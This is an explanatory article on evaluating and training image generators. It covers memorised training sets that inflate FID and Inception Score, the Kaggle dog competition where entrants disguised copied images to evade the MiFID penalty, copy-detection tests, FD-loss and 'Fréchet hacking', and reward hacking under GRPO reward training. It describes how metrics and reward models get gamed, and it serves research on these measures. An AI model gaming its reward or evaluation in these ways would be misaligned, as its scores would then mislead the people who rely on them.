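Checking for low variety can catch a generator that stores one image per class, but not one that replays its whole training set, because that set is as varied as the data it came from. Lucic and colleagues called such a generator a "memory GAN" and argued that it would score perfectly on both the Inception Score and the FID. Its FID is perfect when the reference images are the training set itself, because both sets then have the same mean and covariance. Its Inception Score, however, only matches that of the training photographs.

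Switching to a separate test set barely helps. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a store of its training images:

| Metric | Trained GAN | Stored training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against the training set | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against the test set | 38.6 | 5.63 |

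Lucic and colleagues estimated the best achievable FID on CIFAR-10 at 5.19 for samples of 10,000 images, so most of the 5.63 is probably sampling error.

The store can also be much smaller. Gulrajani and colleagues trained another GAN on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. It took 32 stored photographs to beat this GAN's Inception Score and 1,024 to beat its FID.

### The Kaggle dog competition

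In 2019, a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, gave entrants a reason to copy training images. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), who include the organisers, describe the results in *On Training Sample Memorization*. Entrants received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs from 120 breeds and had to submit code that generated 10,000 new dog pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The code could run for nine hours on one graphics processor. It had no internet access, which ruled out extra photographs and pretrained networks. The top five teams won $2,000 each, and the top 100 received medals. The 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions and chose 1,675 of them for final scoring.

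The organisers expected copying, so they scored entries with a modified metric, the memorisation-informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID). The calculation has three steps:

1. For each generated image, find the training image with the most similar features. The distance between the two is 1 minus the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so it is 0 when the features are identical.
2. Average these distances over all the generated images to get the memorisation distance, s.
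3. If s is below a threshold, τ, divide the FID by s + ε, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Otherwise, leave the FID as it is.

Since s is less than 1, dividing by it raises the FID, and a higher FID is worse. Bai and colleagues do not give the threshold, but the distances in the final scoring ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. The table uses invented entries and a threshold of 0.25.

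| Entry | s | FID | Penalty factor | MiFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest generator | 0.35 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Lightly altered copies | 0.20 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| More altered copies | 0.24 | 14 | 4.17 | 58.3 |
| Copies altered slightly more | 0.26 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The penalty works on the second and third entries, which lose to the honest generator. But the factor drops from 4 to 1 at the threshold, so a cheat can win easily by altering the copies just enough to cross it.

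Because s is an average, a cheater can avoid the penalty without altering the copies. If half the images are exact copies with a distance of 0 and the other half are poor images with a distance of 0.52, s is 0.26 and no penalty applies. The poor images would raise the FID, though.

### What the entrants did

Bai and colleagues read the code of the 1,000 top submissions and found four methods of copying:

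- **Altered photographs.** The code cropped, warped or blended training images, or added noise to them. This was the easiest method to detect, and the penalty generally caught it.
- **Direct mapping.** A network learned to turn each of a list of code numbers into one particular training image.
- **Reconstruction.** An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it, processed the training images and output near-copies.
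- **Memorisation GANs.** These looked like ordinary GANs, but the discriminator first learned only to recognise training images. The entrant then froze it and trained the generator to satisfy it, with a separate input for each training image.

Bai and colleagues report that some entrants used autoencoders and relied on the slight loss of detail from compression to escape the penalty. The researchers do not say how many succeeded, but some copying entries differed enough from the training images to avoid the penalty, and the organisers had to find these by reading code.

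Entrants could tune their entries more easily to the public leaderboard than to the final ranking. The public leaderboard ranked entries during the competition with the Inception network and the training photographs. yabea (2019), who finished second, notes in *Generative Dog Images 2nd place solution (Japanese)* that entrants could calculate this score on their own computers. The final ranking used a different network, NASNet, and added dog photographs that entrants had not seen. The organisers also set the final threshold after submissions closed, so nobody could tune an entry to it.

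The organisers chose NASNet because it best separated known copiers from other entrants, though the two groups overlapped slightly. Entrants could appeal against a wrong penalty, and the organisers reviewed code until they were satisfied that none of the top 100 teams had copied deliberately. They estimated that the metric made this review about five times faster.

Copying was common among the submissions with the best scores, but Bai and colleagues give no total. They refer to "all 500 legitimate models", which might mean that half of the 1,000 reviewed submissions broke the rules, or that they analysed just the best 500 honest ones. They judged that the copying was intentional in almost all the submissions they removed, probably because entrants knew that copying produces a good FID.

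They also did not publish rankings from before and after the penalty, so its effect on individual places is unclear. The entries with the lowest FIDs on both leaderboards were copies, which suggests that copiers would have taken the top places without a penalty. Memorisation GANs reached the top tier, and the organisers banned them after a long debate about whether they counted as legitimate generators.

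Changing the network and the reference photographs also changed the ranks of legitimate entries. Among the 500 legitimate submissions, public and private FID ranks differed by an average of 94.7 places, and only one submission made the top five in both rankings. Bai and colleagues attribute the differences to the choice of network, but the different photographs may have contributed.

### Was there unintentional copying too?

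Bai and colleagues also concluded that unintentional copying is a serious and common problem in popular generators. They based this on the legitimate entries, where the FID and the memorisation distance had a correlation above 0.95, so generators with better FIDs tended to produce images closer to the training photographs.

This evidence is weak because a generator that draws better dogs produces images closer to all real dogs, including those in the training set. Bai and colleagues accept that some correlation is natural, but argue that it should disappear among the top 100 entries because people can barely see differences in quality between them. Yet in the caption to sample images from ranks 1 to 100, they note that quality visibly declines with rank.

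yabea's entry suggests that quality and distance from the training set can improve together. Techniques from BigGAN and an added classifier lowered its FID from about 37 to 15. Two other standard techniques, spectral normalisation and orthogonal initialisation, reduced its similarity to the training images.

### Comparing generated images with held-out ones

Detecting copying requires knowing how close a new real image would normally be to the training set. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) therefore measures the distance to the nearest training image, both for generated images and for real images held out of training. It then compares these distances for every pair of one generated and one held-out image. For a perfect generator, the generated image is further from the training set in half of the pairs. A share well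 below half indicates copying.

Suppose three held-out images have distances of 4, 5 and 6, and three generated images have distances of 1, 2 and 7. If each generated image is paired with each held-out image, the generated one is further away in three of the nine pairs, or a third, which suggests copying. A real test needs more than 20 images of each kind. The held-out images replace MiFID's fixed threshold, so a generator isn't penalized just for producing realistic dogs.

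Meehan and colleagues made a simple model copy its training data more and more closely. Their own test responded strongly, but the Fréchet distance and Sajjadi and colleagues' precision-recall curves hardly changed.

Like MiFID, the test can miss copied images when poor images offset them. If half the generated images have a distance of 0 and half a distance of 9, the generated image is further away in exactly half of the pairs. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into regions and test each separately. But *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that a generator still escaped detection when it output training points 40% of the time and poor samples otherwise.

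Their alternative examines each training point x separately. A generated point is a copy of x if it lies in a ball B around x that meets two conditions:

q(B) ≥ λ p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

Here p(B) and q(B) are the probabilities that a real point and a generated point fall in the ball. The user chooses λ, which sets how overrepresented the ball must be, and γ, which limits its size. The copy rate is the share of generated points that meet this definition, which is 40% in the example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could escape this test too by applying a colour filter to its training images, which moves them far from the originals in pixel space.

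Results on trained generators are less convincing. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN on three ImageNet classes, and it appeared to copy at almost every truncation setting. But they had only 50 held-out photographs per class, and the two copied regions they illustrate had z-scores of −1.46 and −1.00, which chance could easily produce.

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found a more serious problem. They replaced the training set in Meehan and colleagues' test with test images that the generators had never seen. The results were almost the same, so the test was mostly measuring something other than copying, probably reduced variety. That could also explain the BigGAN result, since truncation reduces variety.

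Stein and colleagues recommend searching directly for copied training images, even though this takes more work. They searched 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and found exact copies from most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10. They found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet or two other large datasets, although some images reproduced a training image's content without matching its pixels.

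### Making the metric need a large sample

Gulrajani and colleagues tried to design a metric on which a stored training set would score worse than a good generator. They proved that if a metric can always be estimated accurately from m generated images, it must give nearly the same value to a good generator and to a store of m² images from that generator. For example, a random sample of 1,000 images from a store of a million has no repeats about 61% of the time, and a sample without repeats can't be used to tell the store from the generator.

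A useful benchmark therefore needs far more generated images than the training set contains. The CNN divergence, for example, uses 25 million. It trains a new network to distinguish generated images from real test images, and a higher score means the network separates them more easily. If the generator only repeats a limited set of stored images, the network can learn to recognise them.

On CIFAR-10, a GAN beat the stored training set with a lower score, 12.97 against 14.62. On the small ImageNet photographs, a stored set had to contain more than a million images to beat a GAN, compared with 1,024 when the metric was the FID.

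However, the metric has its own bias. The GAN had been trained against a network similar to the metric's, and two other kinds of generator scored worse than the stored images, at 16.17 and 18.11. The metric's results can also vary with the software, and its network can memorise a small test set.

### Copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models can copy heavily when they have little training data. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports memorisation of 29.2% for a model trained on 10,000 photographs of faces and 98% for one trained on 1,000. But a good FID doesn't imply copying. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a diffusion model that reached an FID of 5.4 with no detected copies and began to copy only later in training.

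The FID can also get worse when copying is uneven. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a model trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with duplicated images produced 16,605 copies in a sample of 50,000. Its FID was 26.46 with the copies and 4.70 without them. A model trained without duplicates had an FID of 3.90. The copies probably hurt the score because the model repeated a few images far too often, whereas a memory GAN repeats all its images equally.

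Some researchers no longer rely on the FID alone. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) measures the Fréchet distance against test data and applies Meehan and colleagues' statistic only to models with similar distances, so that differences in quality aren't mistaken for copying. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) uses both the FID and a search for copies to select generators of embryo images. But the search covered only 50 images per model and setting, and a generator that copied 2% of the time would produce no copies in 36% of such samples.

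These searches still rely on thresholds. The embryo study flagged images whose similarity to a training image exceeded 0.85, while *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 with the same similarity network. *SolidMark* (2025) argues that counting images beyond a single threshold does not show how the similarities are distributed.

Another common rule counts an image as a copy if it is less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second-nearest. This rule can miss a near-copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because the near-copy is about equally far from both instances.

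Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) showed in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the rule also misses a gradual drift towards the training data. They trained models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and gave them the same random noise. The models' images grew more alike early in training but later diverged, and some began to resemble the nearest faces in their own model's training set. This happened while the error on unseen images was still falling, which is usually a sign that training should continue. The rule flagged fewer than one image in a thousand. The effect may be weaker in large models, because this experiment used small grey photographs and tiny training sets.

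*Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* (2026) proposes a score without a threshold. At every distance, it compares the share of generated images within that distance of a training image with the share of real images that are. It adds up the differences only where the generated share is larger, and scales the total so that pure copying scores 1. Poor images can't cancel out copies, because shortfalls at other distances are not subtracted. The generator with distances of 0 and 9, which passed Meehan and colleagues' comparison, scores 0.43. The score requires the true distribution or a large set of held-out images, which are rarely available for small datasets, where copying is most likely.

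## Training a generator directly on the Fréchet distance

For nearly a decade, researchers lowered the FID indirectly, by keeping the designs and settings that scored well. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues used it as the training loss, the quantity a model is trained to minimize. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, compared with 1.68 for real validation photographs.

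### Why the FID seemed impractical as a loss

One can calculate a gradient for the Fréchet distance because the mean and covariance change smoothly with the pixels. But a reliable FID needs about 50,000 generated images, while a training step usually handles between 64 and 1,024. Computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take far too much memory and time.

A single batch gives a badly distorted estimate of the Fréchet distance. Like the thousand stored images, a batch of 1,024 has no variance in at least half of the 2,048 feature directions, however varied the generator's output is. The loss then penalises the generator for a lack of variety caused by the small batch.

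Earlier attempts ran into this limit. According to Yang and colleagues, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj minimised the Fréchet distance in Inception features in 2020, and Doan and colleagues did so in the features of a GAN's discriminator, but both groups estimated the distance from one batch. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator called pMF-B using a single-batch estimate, its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

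### How FD-loss works

Their method, FD-loss, uses many images to estimate the distance but only a few to calculate the gradient. It starts from a generator that has already finished its normal training:

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the real training images' features. This happens only once.
2. Generate a large set of images, such as 50,000, and store their features in a queue.
3. At each training step, generate 1,024 new images, add their features to the queue and drop the oldest 1,024.
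4. Calculate the Fréchet distance between the whole queue and the real images.
5. Adjust the generator using gradients from the 1,024 new images only, treating the older features as fixed numbers.

A second version stores no features. It keeps a running average of the mean, μ, and of M, which holds the average product of every pair of features:

μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch

M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch

Σ = M − μμᵀ

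With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the average. This version lowered the FID of pMF-B to 0.81 and that of pMF-H, the largest model in the same family, from 2.29 to 0.72. Both models are one-step generators, which produce an image in a single pass through the network instead of by repeated denoising.

FD-loss can also turn a multi-step model into a one-step generator. JiT-L is a diffusion model that normally runs its network 200 times per image and has an FID of 2.59. When limited to a single pass, it produced useless images, with an FID of 291.59. After training with FD-loss, it reached an FID of 0.77 in a single pass.

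A generator trained with FD-loss can score a lower FID than real photographs without its images being more realistic than photographs. FID is measured against ImageNet's training set, and FD-loss trains the generator to reproduce that set's mean and covariance. The validation photographs are a separate collection, and their FID is 1.68. Sampling error probably accounts for less than half of that, because 50,000 generated images should have a similar sampling error and still scored 0.72. The rest seems to come from a slight difference between the two sets of photographs.

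Variety seems to have improved too. The recall of pMF-H rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while its precision fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Both are now close to the values for validation photographs, 0.66 and 0.75.

### Six feature spaces instead of one

Several generators had beaten the validation photographs on the FID before FD-loss existed, although people could still tell their images from real ones. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed FDr6, which repeats the comparison in six feature spaces. For each network, it divides the generator's distance by that of real validation photographs:

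ratio = FD(generated, training set) / FD(validation, training set)

FDr6 is the average of the six ratios. Validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower scores are better. Dividing by the validation photographs' distance puts the networks on a common scale, which is necessary because that distance is 56.87 with one network and 0.04 with another.

Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the other four are transformers. DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without labels, while SigLIP2 and CLIP learned from captioned images. The table shows the six ratios for three generators after training on the Inception distance alone. All three have an FID of 0.72.

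| Generator | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 10.81 | 10.27 | 4.86 |
| iMF-XL | 0.43 | 1.04 | 4.54 | 4.25 | 12.17 | 13.64 | 6.01 |
| JiT-H | 0.43 | 1.92 | 5.39 | 13.21 | 20.70 | 19.44 | 10.18 |

These generators have similar FIDs, but the distances measured with the other networks vary widely. SigLIP2 and CLIP contribute at least about two thirds of the total in every row, so FDr6 depends mostly on two networks trained with captions.

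FDr6 also shares a weakness with the FID, because it compares only means and covariances in each space. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not offer FDr6 as a replacement for human judgement.

### Where the two measures disagree

The size of the queue gave an early warning. These results are for pMF-B, trained on the Inception distance:

| Generated images behind each estimate | FID | FDr6 |
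|---|---|---|
| No FD-loss training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| 1,024 (current batch only) | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| 5,000 | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 11.15 |
| 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Running averages, β = 0.999 | 0.81 | 10.81 |

With a queue of 500,000, the FID was still far better than before training, but FDr6 was worse. The ratios for ConvNeXt, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP all rose, and only those for Inception and DINOv2 improved.

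Yang and colleagues blame stale features, which come from earlier versions of the generator, but age can't be the whole explanation. The running averages gave the best results in the table even though the average contribution to them is about 1,000 steps old, compared with about 244 steps for the average feature in a queue of 500,000.

Results differed more clearly between feature spaces, as the next table shows, again for pMF-B. None of this training used CLIP, so the CLIP ratio is the fairest comparison.

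| Feature space used for training | FID | FDr6 | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 worsened the FID but improved FDr6 more than training on Inception did. Yang and colleagues judged from sample images that the resulting generators produced objects with better structure than the model with the lowest FID, but their study with human raters did not compare these versions.

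To push the older metrics as far as possible, they also trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score itself, with a learning rate 100 times higher than normal. The model reached an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times that of real photographs. Its FID improved to 2.09, even though its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours and its FDr6 was 50.66. The result supports Salimans and colleagues' warning against training on the Inception Score.

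### Evidence that the images improved

At the normal learning rate, the results were much better. Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to choose which of two grids of nine images from the same class had higher visual fidelity, and collected 2,929 votes. In all three families of generators, the raters preferred the version trained with FD-loss to the original. Against real photographs, pMF-H with FD-loss did better than the other generators tested, but the raters still preferred the photographs.

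The versions in this study were trained with FD-loss on the SigLIP2, Inception and MAE feature spaces together. The pMF-H version has an FID of 0.77 and an FDr6 of 1.89. The votes therefore support FD-loss with three feature spaces, but the study did not include the model with an FID of 0.72.

In medical imaging, generated images can be tested without relying on people's opinions of how they look. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied FD-loss to models that generate liver and brain scans to fit a given outline of organs and tumours. They added the generated scans to the training data of a second network, which learns to outline tumours, and tested that network on real scans from other patients.

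The score is the overlap between the predicted and true tumour outlines, where 100% is perfect:

| Training of the scan generator | First liver dataset | Second liver dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Without FD-loss | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| FD-loss, Inception features | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| FD-loss, features from a network trained on abdominal scans | 52.3% | 64.5% |

FD-loss therefore improved an outcome that it did not target, but only with suitable features. The Inception network learned from everyday photographs, and training on its features made the generated scans less useful. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Marshall and colleagues used the same test scans to choose the best of four networks for each dataset and to measure the gains. On brain scans, the improvement was only one or two percentage points, and ordinary methods such as rotating and rescaling real scans did slightly better.

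FD-loss has since spread to other kinds of generator. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply it to synthetic speech in *Fréchet Distance Loss on Speech Representations for Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports much lower FIDs for models that build an image piece by piece.

### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) named the failures of FD-loss "Fréchet hacking". In Fréchet hacking, the distance used for training keeps falling while the images, or the distances in other feature spaces, stop improving or get worse.

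In their simplest demonstration, they froze the generator pMF-B and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower the FID when added to all its images. The pattern visibly damages the images, yet it reduces the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Chen's optimised noise had matched the statistics of only 512 photographs, whereas this pattern improves a generator's score at the usual scale of evaluation.

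The second demonstration follows JiT-B, the smallest JiT model, as it trains on the Inception distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to feature spaces that never change. Each network overlooks some differences between real and generated images, and long training gives the generator time to accumulate faults of exactly that kind. Their remedy, also called AdvFD, adds a network that keeps learning. Training alternates between two steps:

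- **Update the generator.** Reduce the Fréchet distance in the three fixed feature spaces, plus a small multiple of the distance in the adaptive one.
- **Update the adaptive network.** Hold the generator fixed and change the network so that the distance between real and generated images grows.

This resembles a GAN, except that the second network, which is adaptive, outputs a list of features instead of a real-or-fake score for each image. It starts as a copy of the Inception network.

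The adaptive network's objective is itself easy to game. Multiplying all its features by a constant c multiplies the Fréchet distance by c², so the network could raise the distance without finding any new difference between the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features:

whitened features = (features − μ_r) Σ_r^(−½)

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of the real images' features in the adaptive network. After whitening, real features have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, so a constant factor cancels out. Without whitening, the FID of JiT-B rose to 10.69 and its images degraded severely. With whitening, the FID was 0.79, compared with 1.00 for FD-loss alone.

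A better test is the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither method used in training. AdvFD lowered this average by 29% to 41% for the three JiT models, but by only 6% and 7% for the two larger pMF models, which already scored better. Adding a frozen copy of the Inception network instead of an adaptive one made all the metrics worse than FD-loss alone, so the benefit came from letting the network adapt.

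Gao and colleagues did not ask human raters to compare the images. They also used the same three networks to compare settings, such as the weight of the adaptive distance, so those networks were not completely independent of the method's development.

One of their results may show a different problem. With extra training to match AdvFD's compute, FD-loss's FDr6 rose from 5.53 to 7.70, while the average for the three unused networks barely changed, from 8.45 to 8.63. The average for the three training networks must therefore have risen from about 2.6 to 6.8. If the generator were hacking the metric, the training distances should keep falling, so this run looks more like unstable training.

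### FDr6 as a target

FDr6 was itself partly a training target from the start, because the recommended version of FD-loss trains on three of its six networks. The published ratios make it possible to separate the two halves:

| Generator | FDr6 | Three networks used in training | Three other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H, original | 6.87 | 7.65 | 6.09 |
| pMF-H, FD-loss | 1.89 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
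| pMF-H, AdvFD | 1.74 | 0.98 | 2.50 |
| JiT-H, original | 7.66 | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| JiT-H, FD-loss | 2.65 | 0.85 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H, AdvFD | 1.80 | 0.67 | 2.93 |

The other networks also show a large improvement, so most of the gain is probably real. But on the training networks, three of the four trained models score better than real photographs. These low ratios pull down the average and partly hide the gap that remains on the other networks. For example, a generator could reach an FDr6 of 1 by averaging 0.5 on the training networks and 1.5 on the rest.

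Researchers are now competing on this score. In July 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported a clear lead over FD-loss on FDr6 in *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation*. In September, Zhang, Shi and colleagues lowered the score of pMF-H to 1.45 in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*. Their method uses the same training networks as FD-loss but describes the features in each space with several bell-shaped distributions instead of one, which makes it harder to match the statistics without matching the images.

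Zhang and colleagues also compared six losses that used only Inception features. FD-loss had the worst FDr6, at 13.05, while the others scored between 11.32 and 12.73. The formula used for evaluation was therefore not the best one for training, even when every loss used the same features.

Researchers are beginning to exclude scores that a generator was trained to optimise. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) leave the FID of 0.72 out of their comparison because FD-loss optimises FID directly. Their own generator trains on ConvNeXt features, so they drop ConvNeXt from FDr6 and average the other five ratios. When they switched to training on three of those five networks, the average improved from 11.23 to 6.13, while FID worsened from 1.38 to 1.65. They warn that the improvement is not an independent result.

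Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, first testing whether a better feature space would be enough by training pMF-H on DINOv2 alone. The distance between the generated images and the training photographs fell from 1.81 to 1.01 times that of validation photographs, an almost perfect score. Images of some classes, such as a lizard, became hard to tell from photographs, but a typewriter still had an implausible key layout.

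They then trained on ten networks at once, giving the most weight to those with the worst ratios, and evaluated with fourteen. Like MIND, their metric replaces the Fréchet distance with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares sorted projections of the features. Real validation photographs again score 1.

| Networks | pMF-H with FD-loss | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| All fourteen | 2.05 | 1.30 |
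| Ten used in the new training | about 2.08 | about 1.20 |
| Four held out | 1.98 | 1.54 |

The gap to real photographs shrank by about four fifths on the networks used in training, but by less than half on the four held-out networks. The held-out result is better evidence of how much the generator improved. A gain on Feng and colleagues' metric doesn't rule out gaming, because ten of its fourteen feature spaces were also used in training. They argue that it does, because they never train on the sliced Wasserstein distance.

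Feng and colleagues also checked their new images with PickScore, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. The images scored higher than the FD-loss model's in 71.2% of matched pairs and higher than real photographs in 63.6% of classes, although the generator still falls short of real photographs on their own metric. The human raters in April preferred photographs to the model that this training started from, and nobody has reported a similar vote on the new one. PickScore may therefore overrate generated images.

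## Reward scores as training targets for image and language models

PickScore is a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to predict which output they would prefer. Feng and colleagues used it only to check their finished images, but it can also be a training target. Developers use reward models' scores to train image generators and language models.

### How training on a reward works

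To build a reward model, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The network gives each output a score, r, and training fits the scores to the recorded choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of 1 point means that A should win about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.

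In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model usually stays fixed, so the generator can exploit the same mistakes throughout training.

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, multiplied by a constant, β:

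objective = E[r(x)] − β KL( p ‖ p₀ )

Here p is the current model and p₀ the starting one. The distribution that maximises this objective is:

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β), rescaled to add up to 1

Suppose the starting model draws three kinds of lynx equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. With β = 0.5, the best shares are 42%, 35% and 23%. With β = 0.05, they are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Without a penalty (β = 0), the best model draws only the first kind. Guidance follows the same formula, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward and w = 1/β.

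### Why one image per prompt is enough

The average reward for a prompt can't exceed the reward of the best single image for that prompt. A generator that always returns that image therefore gets the highest possible score, just as a generator with one image per class gets the highest Inception Score. The images still differ from prompt to prompt because users supply the prompts, but nothing in the reward keeps the generator from returning the same image each time a prompt is repeated.

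Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how training moves towards this result. They divide the possible images for a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or styles. If mode k has a share w_k of the images and an average reward r_k, and r̄ is the average reward over all the images, the share changes at this rate:

dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − r̄)

Modes with above-average rewards grow, which raises the average and puts more modes below it. If two modes start with equal shares and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the ratio between their shares grows as e^(0.1t), so the first has 99.3% of the images by t = 50. A smaller difference in reward only makes this take longer. The same process can then continue within the dominant mode, as long as some of its images have higher rewards than others.

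The equation is a simplification, since training changes a network's weights and not the shares directly. But one common training method may make small differences matter even more. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates a group of images for each prompt and converts each reward, R, into an advantage:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Three images with rewards of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three images with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 get the same advantages. A small difference in reward can therefore change the generator as much as a large one.

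### Flow-GRPO, with and without the penalty

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO, previously a method for language models, to flow matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. These models normally turn the same noise image into the same picture every time. Flow-GRPO adds randomness at each step so that the model can produce different pictures and learn from their rewards. The added randomness also makes the penalty easy to calculate. At each step, the penalty is the squared distance between the average next images of the current and starting models, divided by twice the variance of the added noise.

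They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards in separate runs. One used an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, another compared the lettering in an image with the requested text, and the third was PickScore. They then rated images generated from a separate set of prompts with scores they had not trained on, including DeQA, which responds to distortions and artefacts, and ImageReward, another model of human preference.

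| Reward used in training | Penalty | Reward before | Reward after | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.59 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
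| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For objects and lettering, the penalty barely lowered the reward and prevented a clear loss of quality. An object detector can count four giraffes in an ugly picture, so without the penalty nothing kept the pictures attractive.

Without the penalty, both quality scores rose in the PickScore results, but the images for each prompt converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures. None of the scores in the comparison could measure this, because each is calculated from one image at a time. The evidence that the collapse happened and that the penalty prevented it comes from sample images.

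Much of the gain on objects seems to be real. The model was trained on prompts with two to four objects, but its accuracy on prompts with five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Its score for placing objects on a separate benchmark rose from 0.285 to 0.545. Both checks are also automatic, but the separate benchmark uses different prompts and a wider range of objects and relationships.

The penalty slows training, and Liu, Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking, in which the reward rises while quality or variety falls. Later papers still describe the penalty as part of the method. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) says it protects against reward hacking, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) adds that it helps the model retain abilities from its original training.

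### Rewarding variety across a group

The penalty protects variety only indirectly, by holding the generator near a model that had more of it. DiverseGRPO instead adds variety to the reward:

1. Generate a group of N images for one prompt.
2. Measure the difference between each pair with DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgements of similarity.
3. Sort the images into clusters of similar ones.
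4. Give each image a bonus of √(N/n), where n is the size of its cluster, and add 0.7 times the bonus to its ordinary reward.

If 18 of 24 images are front views of an elephant and 6 are side views, the bonus is 1.15 for a front view and 2 for a side view. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the two modes would settle at about 55% and 45% instead of 100% and 0%, where the rarer mode's larger bonus makes up for its lower reward.

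Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual penalty is divided by the noise variance, which is largest in those steps, so it is weakest when the generator settles the overall composition. Their method leaves out the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

They compared the full DiverseGRPO method with Flow-GRPO on two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1-dev, using two reward models, PickScore and HPSv3. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Flow-GRPO and the second is for DiverseGRPO. The FID here compares the images with those of the model before reward training, not with photographs.

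| Model and reward | Average DreamSim difference (higher is more varied) | FID from the starting model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, PickScore | 0.128 → 0.152 | 56.2 → 43.1 | 0.881 → 0.884 |
| Flux, PickScore | 0.138 → 0.158 | 68.7 → 62.5 | 0.875 → 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion, HPSv3 | 0.163 → 0.185 | 34.0 → 29.8 | 0.845 → 0.846 |

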